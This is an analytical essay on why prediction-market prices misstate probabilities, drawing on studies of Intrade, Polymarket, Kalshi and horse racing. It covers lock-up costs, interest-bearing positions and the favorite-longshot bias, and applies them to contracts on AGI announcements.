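When traders disagree, the market price depends on how many on each side choose not to trade. *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (Antweiler, 2012) argues that the two sides of a bet put up different amounts of money, which biases the price. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents, and one trader thinks it is worth 22 cents while another thinks it is worth 18. Both expect to gain 2 cents by trading, but the optimist puts up 20 cents for an expected return of 10%, and the skeptic puts up 80 cents for 2.5%. If each could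 earn 8% elsewhere over the life of the contract, only the optimist would trade. Every Yes contract needs a matching No, so the price has to rise until betting against the event pays well enough. Above 50 cents, the skeptic puts up less money than the optimist, and the price falls below the average belief.

Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, sets out Antweiler's formula for how many contracts a risk-averse trader wants. In terms of *D*, it becomes:

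Yes: (*w*/*α*) × [ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*c*/(*D* − *c*))]

No: (*w*/*α*) × [ln((*c* − 1 + *D*)/(1 − *c*)) − ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))]

Here *w* is the trader's wealth and *α* measures risk aversion. Setting each line to zero gives the same limits as before, *pD* and 1 − (1 − *p*)*D*, so risk aversion changes how much people bet but not the prices at which they start betting. The second line has no solution if *c* is below 1 − *D*, because logarithms are defined only for positive numbers. Below that price, No isn't worth buying even for someone certain the event won't happen. With payout two years away and interest at 4%, the cutoff is 7.7 cents.

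Page and Clemen (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* by counting the people who drop out. In their model, traders don't mind risk, and each bets a whole fixed budget or nothing. Suppose the price is 20 cents and traders want a 10% return over the life of the contract. People who believe the probability is between 12% and 22% then stay out, a range that extends eight points below the price but only two above it.

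The unequal gap isn't enough to raise the price, because a budget that buys four Yes contracts at 20 cents buys only one No contract at 80. If beliefs were spread evenly across the gap, the market would lose as many Yes contracts as No contracts, and the price wouldn't move. The argument also has to assume that beliefs about a longshot become more common further below the price. The market then loses more No contracts than Yes contracts, and the price rises. That assumption holds for many ordinary distributions, including any symmetric one with a single peak. Page and Clemen simulated markets of 10,000 traders, and discounting pulled the price toward 50 cents every time, whether or not the traders disliked risk.

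### What happened on Intrade

To test the prediction, Page and Clemen collected 512,612 trades from 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade that opened between 2002 and 2007. The markets lasted 205 days on average, and the longest lasted 649. Since markets on the same election aren't independent, they grouped related markets and drew ten trades at random from each group. This kept a few heavily traded presidential contracts from dominating the results.

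Contracts at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and contracts at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. Prices were less accurate in political markets, where contracts at those prices paid out 10.9% and 92.8% of the time. As the model predicts, the errors were larger when payout was more than 100 days away, in both political and other markets.

Interest at 4% can account for less than half of this overpricing. If the money is locked up for 205 days, a trader who correctly put the chance of Yes at 15.3% would buy No only once Yes reached 17.2 cents. Lock-up costs could therefore add about 1.9 points to the price, out of an observed error of 4.7 points. Political markets lasted 257 days on average, so lock-up costs could explain about 2.5 points of their 9.1-point error.

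Traders may have wanted a return much higher than 4%. Page and Clemen tested a strategy of buying everything above 50 cents and selling everything below it on the later half of their markets. It returned 9.55% on average, and a trader would need a discount rate of 25% for the gain to disappear. They suggest that some traders might have rates that high, because money in a one-year contract can't be used for a series of short bets. Someone who expects to earn 2% per trade gives up more than 10% by missing five of them. This could also explain why the bias remained even though Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000.

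The model does worst at the prices of very unlikely events. With 5% interest and a payout a year away, it predicts no trades below about 5 cents or above about 95, but people on Intrade did trade at those prices. Intrade prices also looked more accurate near zero and a dollar, where the model predicts the largest bias. Page and Clemen suspect that the traders who remained at these extremes enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price. The error measured at 20 cents therefore can't simply be applied to a contract at 2 cents.

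Contracts that pay out later may also differ in other ways that affect their prices. Traders know less about distant events, and different kinds of people may bet on them. Page and Clemen show that discounting could produce the pattern, but they can't separate it from these other causes with their data.

### Measuring the discount on Polymarket

Gebele and Matthes tried to isolate the discount by looking at outcomes that were almost certain. They start from a simple equation:

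price = probability × *D*

If the probability is close to 1, the price is close to *D*. The study selected markets from Polymarket's records through 2025 that lasted at least two weeks and in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row, then removed those with large later reversals. For each length of time to payout, it took the highest prices, on the assumption that traders had the least doubt about those outcomes, and converted the gap between those prices and a dollar into an annual rate.

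The average rate was 3.06% using only the most expensive contracts, and 4.36% or 6.89% using slightly lower price cutoffs. The rate was high in the last days before payout, when a tiny discount becomes a large annual rate. With more time left, it fell, leveled off at about 20 days, and rose again to a peak at 230 to 260 days.

Correcting for this discount removed much of the error that grows with time to payout in contracts priced at 90 cents or more. The gap between their actual payout and their price grew by 0.0168 percentage points for each extra day to payout, or about 6 points over a year. Dividing each price by the estimated *D* cut that slope by 48%, 60% or 88%, depending on which of the three rates was used. The reduction was 56% to 93% when *D* was estimated from one set of events and tested on another, so the result doesn't come from estimating and testing *D* on the same contracts.

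The rates are probably somewhat too high, because real doubt about an outcome also lowers its price, and the method counts that as discount. Removing the contracts that later reversed also makes the remaining ones look safer than traders could have known at the time. Distant contracts have more time to reverse, so this selection could produce part of the slope that the discount is supposed to explain. The adjustment also had a much smaller effect in a broader set of about 507,000 daily prices, where it reduced the squared gap between prices and actual frequencies by 20% for contracts more than 180 days from payout.

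The equation can't hold for both sides of the same contract. Suppose *D* is 0.96 and the event has a probability of 1%. The equation gives 0.96 cents for Yes and 95.04 cents for No, or 96 cents for the pair. But Polymarket will exchange a pair for a dollar at any time, without waiting for the outcome, so if No really costs 95.04 cents, Yes must cost 4.96. In general, if No costs (1 − *p*)*D*, then Yes costs:

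1 − (1 − *p*)*D* = *pD* + (1 − *D*)

The likely side trades at a discount, and the unlikely side becomes more expensive by nearly the same amount. A comment on Neyman's post explains this in terms of loans. The Yes and No contracts together pay one dollar next year, so they should cost less than a dollar today, but the exchange requires their prices to add up to a full dollar. If it didn't, both sides could be discounted at the same rate, and the ratio of their prices would give the true odds.

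Anyone correcting a longshot's price should therefore start from the No price. Dividing a No price of 95.04 cents by 0.96 gives a 99% probability of No, and so the correct 1% for Yes, though this works only if the Yes price is at the top of the no-trade range. Dividing the Yes price of 4.96 cents by 0.96 would raise it to 5.17 cents, further from the true 1%.

### Convertible No positions

On some Polymarket events, traders can get part of their money back early. In an election that exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, will win, a trader who holds No on A and No on B receives one dollar if A or B wins and two dollars if C wins. That is the same as a certain dollar plus a Yes contract on C. Polymarket lets the trader make this exchange before the election, so they get the dollar right away and only the value of the Yes contract stays tied up until the result.

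The more outcomes there are, the smaller the discount on each. If a trader holds No on *m* outcomes that have almost no chance, the average price of those contracts should be about:

1 − (1 − *D*)/*m*

With *D* at 0.96, a single No contract would cost 96 cents. In an event with eight candidates, seven of them hopeless, the hopeless candidates' No contracts would cost about 99.4 cents each, so Yes would cost about 0.6 cents. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain prices were closer to a dollar in convertible markets, and generally closer in events with six to eight outcomes than in those with three to five. Conversion fees weaken the effect.

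This comparison is better evidence for lock-up costs than the one between short and long contracts, because it comes from one exchange and the formula predicts the order in advance. But this kind of conversion works only if the outcomes exclude each other. AGI contracts with different deadlines overlap, so two No contracts can both lose, and there is no guaranteed dollar to release.

### A simulated market

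We can't observe the true probability of an event in a real market, so Maresca built artificial markets and set the probability to either 5% or 95%. Each market had ten traders, all played by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, with $10,000 apiece. Each trader saw 200 random draws with the event's true probability, enough to estimate it fairly accurately, and then traded for ten rounds. Afterward the traders could invest their remaining cash elsewhere.

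Maresca ran 400 such markets, varying whether the contract paid out in four days or two years and whether positions earned interest. Over two years, the safe outside investment returned 8% and a risky one was expected to return 20%. In the two-year markets with interest, positions earned the same 8% on their final market value.

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
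|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of last price, in points | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in contracts | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Final bid-ask spread, in cents | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Without interest, the longer wait increased the average error by 0.72 points. Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model to fit the experiment had predicted a bias of about 6 points. Interest removed about 83% of the increase, but that percentage is imprecise because the increase was so small. When Maresca measured prices by the midpoint between bid and ask, the final-round increase was only 0.4 points and could have been due to chance. The drop in participation was much clearer, and interest reversed most of it.

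### Why the estimates differ

The simulation's 0.72 points is the increase in the average size of errors in either direction, so it is not directly comparable with the other figures. It can understate a shift toward 50 cents when some prices were already too low. But the total error in the long markets averaged 2.8 points, and the bias can't have been larger than that, so the prediction of 6 points was clearly wrong for these traders.

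The prediction may be partly at fault. For an event with a true probability of 5%, Maresca's version of the model gives a price of 11.5 cents. But a trader with the model's average belief, 5.4%, who can earn only 4% a year elsewhere, wouldn't buy Yes above 5.0 cents or buy No until Yes cost 12.7 cents. The predicted price is inside that range, so almost nobody in the model trades, and the price depends on a few traders with unusual beliefs. That makes it a poor guide to where the market price will settle.

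The artificial traders also seem to have ignored part of the cost of waiting. If Yes costs less than 7.4 cents, buying No can't return 8% over two years, even if No is certain to win. The average error over all ten rounds was 2.1 points, so the unlikely side typically traded at about 7 cents or less. Many buyers of No must therefore have accepted less than the guaranteed return available outside the market, unless they planned to resell before trading ended. Human traders may do this too, as some apparently did with the Jesus contract, but a simulation with one language model isn't enough to establish how common it is.

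Maresca suggests that earlier estimates were too high because distant events are also more uncertain, which is a fair objection to treating all of Page and Clemen's error as lock-up cost. However, Maresca seems to misread their result as a bias of 4.7 to 10.9 points for contracts more than 100 days from payout. The 4.7 matches the error at 20 cents across all their markets, regardless of the time left. The 10.9 matches the percentage of political contracts at 20 cents that paid out, not the size of an error.

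For a very unlikely event on an exchange that pays no interest, Gebele and Matthes's rates are probably the best starting point, because they come from real-money markets and from the prices in question. At their rates of 3.06% to 6.89% a year, a Yes contract on an impossible event would cost 3 to 6 cents with a year to go and 9 to 18 cents with three years to go. The three-year figures are much less certain, because over 90% of the daily prices in their data come from contracts within 180 days of payout. All of these figures also assume that somebody wants to buy Yes at the seller's minimum price, since without buyers no trade happens at that price.

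### What the exchanges pay now

Kalshi announced in *Great deal. Bad graphic design* that it would pay 4.05% interest on cash and open positions from October 10, 2024. By December 2026 the rate was 3.50%, and Kalshi can change it at any time. The interest covers every open prediction market position, including the AGI ladders. Kalshi calculates it daily from the last traded prices and pays it monthly, but only to eligible users in the United States whose balance averages at least $250 over the month.

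The interest depends on a position's market value, so it most helps people who bet against longshots. A No contract at 95 cents earns about 3.3 cents a year, while the matching Yes contract earns less than 0.2 cents. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts traded closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, especially when the payout was far off. This fits the theory, but the exchanges also differ in their users, fees and rules.

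Polymarket pays a 4.00% "holding reward" only on selected events. In March 2026, it listed 13 of them, including the 2028 US presidential election, control of Congress and whether certain national leaders would leave office before 2027. None concerned AI. Traders in a new AGI contract would therefore bear the full cost of locking up their money unless Polymarket added the contract to the list.

The reward could make other long contracts less accurate. Polymarket pays it on both Yes and No, so someone who holds equal numbers of each in a listed event earns about 4% whatever the outcome. Gebele and Matthes point out that traders who can do this may want a higher return before they put money into a contract without the reward. They have not yet seen a clear effect of this kind in the data.

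## Do buyers overpay for unlikely outcomes?

Price steps, fees and waiting time can make a cheap contract cost more than it is worth, even if every trader estimates its probability correctly. Buyers may also overpay, as racetrack bettors have for decades and many people on Kalshi and Polymarket do. Buyers of contracts below 10 cents often lose a large share of their money, but the prices are usually off by about two percentage points or less.

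### From racetracks to prediction markets

At American racetracks, the odds depend on how bettors divide their money among the horses, so a horse's share of the bets works like a price. In 1949 the psychologist R. M. Griffith reported that bettors put too much money on horses with little chance of winning and too little on the likely winners, a pattern now called the favorite-longshot bias. Dowie found the same bias in British racing in 1976, according to *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026). In 1977 Ali compared the chances implied by the betting with the results of more than 20,000 races, and found that the betting overstated low chances and understated high ones, according to *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026).

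Buyers do not overpay for longshots in every market. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) cites studies of baseball and hockey betting that found the reverse. Results from early prediction markets were also mixed. Berg and Rietz found no overpricing of longshots on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small research exchange that charged no fees. On Intrade, however, longshots were too expensive, mainly when payout was far off.

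### Kalshi's prices in the last ten days

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. For each contract, they took the last price before the market closed and, where people had traded earlier, the price at 24-hour intervals going back up to ten days. This gave them 313,972 prices, counting both Yes and No. They left out contracts with less than $1,000 in trading volume or a final spread above 20 cents. About two-thirds of the prices were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents.

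Buyers of contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost more than 60% on average after fees. The losses shrank as the price rose, and buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit.

Fees account for little of the loss on longshots. Suppose a longshot returns 40 cents per dollar spent, a loss of 60%. A fee of 7% of the price raises the cost to $1.07 and the loss to 62.6%. Across all prices, the average return was −20% before fees. An earlier version of *Makers and Takers* (2025) put it at −22% after fees, but that calculation applied fees to both makers and takers. Only takers paid fees in those years, so the true effect was smaller.

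The average return before fees can be −20%, even though every dollar one trader loses goes to another, because the average counts each contract equally, however much it cost. Suppose a Yes contract costs 5 cents and pays out $1 only 3% of the time. Its buyer loses 40% on average, while the buyer of No pays 95 cents for a contract worth 97 cents and gains 2.1%. The two returns average −19%, even though the No buyer gains the same 2 cents that the Yes buyer loses.

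Takers had an average return of −31.5% after fees, compared with −9.6% for makers. This is partly because takers bought 56.5% of the contracts priced at 10 cents or less. Makers also lost money on cheap contracts, but they lost less because they waited for a better price. Makers who bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6%.

### A large loss can be a small error

For someone who reads prices as forecasts, the return matters less than the probability error, which is how often contracts paid out minus their price. For a single contract price, the two are linked by a simple formula:

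return = probability error / price

When a contract is overpriced by half a percentage point, the buyer loses on average 50% of the stake at a price of 1 cent, 10% at 5 cents and 1% at 50 cents. If an outcome has no chance of happening, buyers who pay 2 cents for it lose everything, even though the price is only two percentage points too high.

Becker's *Microstructure of Wealth Transfer in Prediction Markets* (2025) reports that Kalshi contracts priced at 5 cents won 4.18% of the time. Buyers lost 16% of their money on average, even though the price overstated the probability by only 0.8 percentage points.

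Bürgi and colleagues' data suggest a somewhat larger error. They fitted a straight line to the difference between outcomes and prices for Yes contracts. With the price *P* in cents, the line for the whole sample is:

probability error = −1.736 + 0.034 × *P*

At 5 cents the error is −1.6 points, so the contract pays out about 3.4% of the time. The error is close to zero at 50 cents and +1.5 points at 95 cents. The table shows the same calculation for their results on smaller groups of contracts.

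| Yes contracts in the Kalshi sample | Error at 5 cents, in points | Error at 95 cents, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.6 | +1.5 |
| Several outcomes can win, as in a ladder | −1.7 | +1.6 |
| Ten days before closing | −1.5 | +1.9 |
| Last price before closing | −1.8 | +1.4 |
| Last price, least-traded fifth | −2.2 | +1.9 |
| Last price, most-traded fifth | −1.5 | +1.4 |
| Prices from 2024 | −1.6 | +2.8 |
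| Prices from early 2025 | −1.7 | +0.1 |

A straight line is only a rough guide at the ends of the price range. At 1 cent it gives an error of −1.7 points, which is impossible because a 1-cent contract that never pays out has an error of only −1 point. This inaccuracy may partly explain why the line gives twice Becker's error at 5 cents, though the two samples also differ. An error of one to two points at 5 cents seems a fair estimate from both.

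Bürgi and colleagues see some evidence that the bias is weakening, because the line became flatter in 2025. The table shows that the improvement was in high-priced contracts. Yes contracts at 95 cents were almost correctly priced by then, while those at 5 cents were as overpriced as before.

### Three answers from the same Polymarket trades

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. They could calculate returns for the roughly 561 million purchases in markets that had settled by the end of the period. They ignored fees and assumed that buyers kept their contracts until payout. Contracts bought for less than 10 cents made up 18% of these purchases but only 1.2% of the money spent, or about $274 million.

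Whether these longshots lost money depends on how one averages their returns. The table gives results for longshots bought below 10 cents and favorites bought at 90 cents or more, with 95% confidence intervals for the longshot returns.

| What gets equal weight | Longshot return | Longshot error, in points | Favorite return | Favorite error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% (−8.4 to −4.2) | +0.24 | +0.28% | +0.27 |
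| Each dollar or share, all purchases pooled | −19.3% (−47.0 to +8.3) | −0.23 | +0.83% | +0.82 |
| Each event | +4.1% (+1.3 to +6.9) | +0.20 | +0.39% | +0.39 |

The pooled loss of 19.3% corresponds to an error of less than a quarter of a percentage point. Dividing the error by the return gives an average share price of about 1.2 cents, and the shares paid out just under 1% of the time. A few big wins or losses can swing the total, so the confidence interval is wide enough that the true return could be positive.

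In the first row, buyers of longshots lost money even though the longshots paid out slightly more often than their prices implied. This can happen because the same pricing error changes the percentage return more when the price is lower. Suppose one contract costs 1 cent and is overpriced by half a point, so its buyers lose 50% on average. Another costs 8 cents and is underpriced by one point, so its buyers gain 12.5% on average. Across the two contracts, the chance of a payout is on average 0.25 points higher than the price implies, but the average return is −18.75%.

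The gain in the last row comes from the way Polymarket groups contracts. An election, for example, is one event with a separate contract for each candidate. At least half of all events contain a single contract, while the largest contains 144. When each contract counts equally, an event with 50 contracts counts 50 times as much as an event with one. Longshots in events with many contracts tended to do worse, so counting each event once raised the average return from −6.3% to about +4%. Weighting each event by the money spent on its longshots lowered the average to −19.3%, because people had spent the most on longshots in events where longshots did badly.

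Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat the event average as secondary because Polymarket groups contracts inconsistently. Some events contain rival answers to one question, and others contain questions that are merely related. The event average also deserves little weight here because two-thirds of the events concern cryptocurrencies, where the average contract below 10 cents lost money. Unless crypto looks very different when averaged by event, the overall gain must come from the remaining third, most of which is sports.

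Favorites provide a second estimate of how overpriced longshots are. Since Yes and No prices add up to about a dollar, a favorite that pays out 0.8 percentage points more often than its price implies has an opposite side that pays out 0.8 points less often than its price implies. This is over three times the quarter-point error measured directly from pooled longshot purchases. The two figures come from different purchases, so neither is wrong, but together they suggest that a quarter of a point may be too low for a typical cheap contract.

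Buyers also overpay at prices above 10 cents. When each contract counts equally, returns are negative at most prices below 50 cents, and losses are largest around 20 to 25 cents. Two of the three OpenAI contracts quoted in April were priced close to that level, at 15 and 26 cents.

As on Kalshi, takers did worse than makers. With each contract counting equally, takers lost 31.2% on longshots and makers lost 3.5%. The difference was much smaller across all purchases pooled together, where takers lost 22.2% and makers lost 17.6%.

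### Technology contracts

Buyers of technology longshots lost about a fifth of their money by either of the two main averages, as the table shows. A new AGI contract would probably be in this category.

| Polymarket category | Longshot return, contracts weighted equally | Longshot return, purchases pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | −20.7% (−35.7 to −5.6) | −18.9% (−42.3 to +4.5) |
| Politics | −16.3% (−23.3 to −9.4) | −46.2% (−68.3 to −24.0) |
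| Crypto | −14.8% (−17.8 to −11.9) | −12.6% (−19.8 to −5.4) |
| Culture | −26.5% (−35.8 to −17.1) | −18.8% (−43.3 to +5.8) |
| Finance | −2.6% (−11.5 to +6.2) | −72.4% (−93.3 to −51.5) |
| Weather | −25.2% (−32.3 to −18.0) | +24.7% (+2.5 to +47.0) |
| Sports | +2.4% (−0.9 to +5.8) | +18.1% (−74.7 to +110.9) |

Technology is one of the smallest categories, with longshot purchases in about 3,650 contracts, so its intervals are wide. Its favorites earned 0.8% on both averages, and those intervals exclude zero.

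Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe give only returns by category, but the formula above shows that the large percentage losses on technology longshots imply modest forecast errors. Technology contracts below 10 cents had a pooled loss of 18.9%, so they were overpriced by less than 1.9 percentage points. If their buyers paid the same average price as longshot buyers in general, 1.2 cents, the error was about 0.2 points. The 0.8% return on favorites implies that they were underpriced by about 0.8 points.

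### Do convertible No positions help?

Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain outcomes were priced closer to a dollar in events with convertible No positions, as expected if lock-up costs are lower there. But when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe pooled purchases, they found larger losses on longshots in these events (25.8%) than in others (9.8%).

These results can be reconciled because a comparison of percentage losses can't show whether conversion made prices more accurate. Suppose conversion lowers the price of a candidate with no chance of winning from 4 cents to 0.6 cents. The buyer loses 100% at either price, but the probability error falls from 4 percentage points to 0.6.

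The returns on favorites are harder to explain. Conversion should have lowered them by bringing favorites' prices closer to a dollar, but they were 1.3% in events with conversion and 0.6% in the others. One possible reason is that these returns aren't annualized, and an election market usually lasts much longer than a bet on today's bitcoin price. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe compared different events, not the same events with and without conversion, so they couldn't isolate its effect.

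### How the error changes as payout approaches

Averages over a contract's whole life can hide large changes. Qiu and Qiu studied Polymarket's contracts on the daily high temperature in ten cities. Their full data cover 2,189 days of weather, counting each city separately, and 8.5 million trades from December 2025 to July 2026. They measured the bias using only the data through May.

Two days before the warmest hour, contracts priced at 10 cents or less were overpriced by about 0.9 points. The error shrank as the forecast became more certain, and between nine and three hours before the warmest hour, these longshots were slightly underpriced. Contrary to the classic bias, favorites priced between 75 and 95 cents were overpriced by about 10 points six hours before the warmest hour, as if traders had become too sure of the forecast.

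Qiu and Qiu also calculated what a bettor would have made in July by staking $10 against every longshot 30 to 48 hours ahead. The 11,924 bets won 97.8% of the time but still lost 0.1% before fees and 0.2% after. Either the overpricing had disappeared by July, or it was too small to show up in a month of data.

Moshrefi looked at an even shorter period, using 23 million Kalshi trades on who would win professional basketball, baseball and hockey games between March and May 2026. Prices matched results closely from about four hours to half an hour before the market closed, but not in the last ten minutes, when the games were nearly over. In those minutes, hockey contracts priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never paid out, so some were overpriced by tens of percentage points. Moshrefi suggests that people holding losing bets were paying for insurance, but notes other possible causes, such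 as well-informed traders having left.

The sports data are of little use for studying trades made long before a contract closes. Moshrefi grouped together all trades made more than four hours before closing, and the errors in that group were small or inconsistent across leagues.

Longer periods matter more for AGI contracts. Le's *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compared prices on Kalshi and Polymarket at different times. In every subject, prices leaned further toward 50 cents the more time was left before payout. Le measured this with a slope that equals 1 when prices are accurate and rises as they get too close to 50 cents. For sports, the slope was between 0.90 and 1.10 in the last 48 hours but 1.74 more than a month before payout.

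If the slope applies to the log odds, as is usual in such corrections, a slope of 1.74 means that a 10-cent contract has a true probability of 2.1%. The price is then almost eight points too high, an error several times what Bürgi and colleagues found in the last ten days. Waiting costs can explain part of it. If the payout is a year away and interest is 4%, a trader who believed the 2.1% figure would bet against the event only at prices above 5.9 cents. The other four cents would need another explanation, such as a higher required return or overly optimistic buyers.

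### Overpaying for Yes at any price

The favorite-longshot bias makes cheap contracts overpriced and expensive ones underpriced, whether they are for Yes or No. Some recent studies have found a different mistake, in which people overpay for Yes whether it costs 10 cents or 90.

Bartlett and O'Hara divided Kalshi markets by who could know the outcome in advance. One group concerned a single company or person, such as whether a chief executive would leave or which words a company would use on its earnings call. The other concerned broad quantities such as inflation, stock indexes and cryptocurrency prices. For each settled market with enough trades, they compared the average price of Yes during the first 80% of its trading with the outcome. They excluded the last 20% because prices move toward zero or a dollar as the answer becomes known.

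In 6,386 markets about one company or person, the price of Yes averaged 4.5 points above how often Yes actually happened. The overpricing was statistically significant in every price band and largest in the middle bands. Contracts priced in the forties paid out only 37% of the time, so they were overpriced by 8.6 points. The average error in the broad markets was only 0.2 points.

An OpenAI announcement of AGI fits the first group well, since a few people at one company decide whether and when to make it. But only a tiny share of the group, 41 markets, concerns what Bartlett and O'Hara call OpenAI governance, while more than half concern Spotify rankings or words said on earnings calls. The 4.5-point average error may therefore reflect how people bet on those two topics. The average error was smaller in politics (1.1 points), sports (1.3) and entertainment (3.1).

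Becker also found that Yes contracts on Kalshi did worse than No contracts at the same price. Bartlett and O'Hara cite a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of more than 35,000 Kalshi markets on what someone would say, in which Yes contracts at 50 cents paid out only about 40% of the time. Quantpedia's *How Wise is the Crowd in Prediction Markets* summarizes a study of similar markets by Deleep and colleagues, who found that an apparent favorite-longshot bias was a general preference for Yes once they accounted for how far along each contract was. The summary gives no figures, so it helps interpret the bias more than estimate its size.

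People may also be too hopeful about stated goals. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. The result concerns individuals' goals, but OpenAI has publicly set itself the goal of building AGI, and its supporters could make the same mistake.

Both the favorite-longshot bias and a preference for Yes make a cheap first rung on a ladder of AGI dates too expensive, which overstates the chance of a very early announcement. They have opposite effects on a last rung that costs more than 50 cents, such as the 62-cent contract on an announcement by any company before 2031. The favorite-longshot bias would make that contract too cheap, which overstates the chance that an announcement comes later or never, while a preference for Yes would make it too expensive and understate that chance.

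### What carries over to contracts that last for years

Almost none of these measurements come from contracts like the AGI ladders. Bürgi and colleagues used only prices from the last ten days before closing, and the markets in their data were most often open for 24 hours. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe could include only contracts that had settled by March 2026, so the purchases in their sample from shortly before that date are all bets that settled quickly. A contract on AGI before 2030 could not have been included.

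The Kalshi errors are close to a pure measure of how much buyers overpay because they cover a short period. At 4% interest, locking up a dollar for ten days costs about a tenth of a cent, which is too little to explain an error of one or two points. Errors measured months ahead, such as those from Le and from Page and Clemen, also include the cost of waiting. Correcting a price for lock-up costs and then subtracting the full long-range error would count that cost twice.

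The effect of thin trading is less clear. On Kalshi, 5-cent contracts in the least-traded fifth of markets were overpriced by 2.2 points just before closing, compared with 1.5 points in the most-traded fifth. The pattern was reversed on Polymarket, where longshots lost 28.7% in the quarter with the most earlier trading and between 4% and 7% in the other three. More trading evidently doesn't guarantee better prices, perhaps because popular events attract more people who bet for fun.

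In a thin market, though, a single mistake can last. *Crowds Believe in You* describes an experiment on Manifold in which researchers' random trades moved prices for weeks, with larger effects in markets with fewer traders. Manifold uses play money, so the size of the effect may not be the same on Kalshi, where traders use real money. Gebele and Matthes warn that quotes in thin markets with a distant payout can also be old or have wide spreads. An apparent bias may then just be a price that nobody has updated.

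Even a well-measured average would be an uncertain correction for AGI contracts. Bürgi and colleagues averaged over 12,403 events, so lucky and unlucky outcomes largely cancelled out. The contracts in an AGI ladder all depend on one event, so their prices will tend to be too high or too low together. If Kalshi's 13 contracts on an announcement by any company all expire worthless, that will be close to a single observation, which is too little to tell whether 62 cents was too much to pay.

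## Why would unlikely outcomes be overpriced, and why does the error last?

*The Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2008) reviews seven explanations for why longshots are overpriced. In some, the cause is buyers' tastes or mistakes. In others, it is the way a market combines the bets of people who disagree or who know different things. Most predict the same basic pattern in prices, so economists have had trouble telling them apart. Each also needs a reason why other traders don't sell longshots until the error is gone.

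### A taste for long odds, or a mistake about them?

In 1965 Martin Weitzman proposed that racetrack bettors like risk. In his account, they know a longshot's true chance of winning but accept a worse average return because they enjoy the prospect of a big win. An older explanation, from Griffith in 1949, is that people overestimate the chances of unlikely outcomes.

Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, use data on 6.4 million starts in American horse races to show that ordinary bets on the winner can't reveal whether bettors overestimate small chances or place extra value on large wins. Bets at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61%, while bets on the favorite in every race lost 5.5%. At exactly 100 to 1, a winning dollar becomes $101, so a 61% loss means that the horse wins about 0.39% of the time. Leaving aside the track's cut, a bettor who finds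 this bet just acceptable may be acting as if the chance were 1 in 101, or about 1%. Or the bettor may know that the chance is 0.39% and value winning $100 about 259 times as much as keeping the dollar, with losing it counted as zero. Either explanation can fit any set of win odds.

The two explanations imply different prices for combined bets such as the exacta, in which the bettor names the first and second horses in order. If bettors misjudge chances one step at a time, the payout per dollar on an exacta should be the product of the payouts on its two steps. If they love risk, they should treat the exacta as one very risky gamble and accept a lower payout. Predictions based on misjudged chances missed the actual exacta prices by 28.0% on average, while those based on a love of risk missed by 34.3%. For bets on the first three horses in order, the errors were 57.4% and 100%.

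This is good evidence against a pure love of risk as the explanation, but it depends on people judging each step of a combined bet separately. Bettors who misjudged the small chance of the whole combination would produce the same prices as risk lovers.

Moskowitz and Vasudevan (2020), in *What Can Betting Markets Tell Us About Investor Preferences and Beliefs?*, reached the opposite conclusion after comparing two types of bet on 36,609 basketball and football games. A moneyline bet is on who wins, so the weaker team offers a small chance of a large payout. A spread bet gives the weaker team a head start in points that makes the bet roughly even. Weaker teams were overpriced in moneyline bets but not in spread bets. Since the head start reflects the expected margin of victory, they argue that bettors judge the teams correctly but overpay for weaker teams because they like long odds. But a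 bettor could know that a team will probably lose by 15 points and still misjudge how often such teams win.

The two sides are closer than they sound. Both can explain prices with a formula that gives small probabilities too much weight, and they differ mainly over whether to call the extra weight a mistake or a preference. Snowberg and Wolfers found that this formula fits the racetrack data closely:

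weight = exp(−(−ln *p*)^0.928)

It turns a true chance of 1% into 1.6%, and 5% into 6.3%. Inverted, it gives a true chance of 3.8% for a contract priced at 5 cents. The two estimates for Kalshi in the previous section were 3.4% and 4.2%. The match may be partly luck, but whatever explains the error among racetrack bettors seems to be enough to explain it among Kalshi's traders.

### When traders disagree

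Ali suggested in 1977 that longshots can be overpriced even if nobody loves risk and the typical bettor is right. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, applied the same reasoning to contracts that pay a dollar. Suppose each trader has a fixed budget, unrelated to their belief, and spends all of it on whichever side looks cheap. The price then settles where:

price = share of the money held by people whose belief is above the price

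Suppose ten traders have $100 each. Nine think an event has a 1% chance, and one enthusiast thinks it has a 30% chance. At a price of 10 cents, the enthusiast buys 1,000 Yes contracts for $100, and the nine skeptics buy 1,000 No contracts for $900. Supply matches demand at a price that implies a 10% chance, but the traders' average belief is 3.9%.

The price would be the same whether the enthusiast thought the probability was 11% or 99%, because the enthusiast would spend the same $100. In general, Manski shows that a price *c* is compatible with any average belief between *c*² and 2*c* − *c*², so a price of 10 cents is compatible with an average belief anywhere from 1% to 19%. The price also depends on how much money each trader has. If the enthusiast had $200, the price would be 18 cents.

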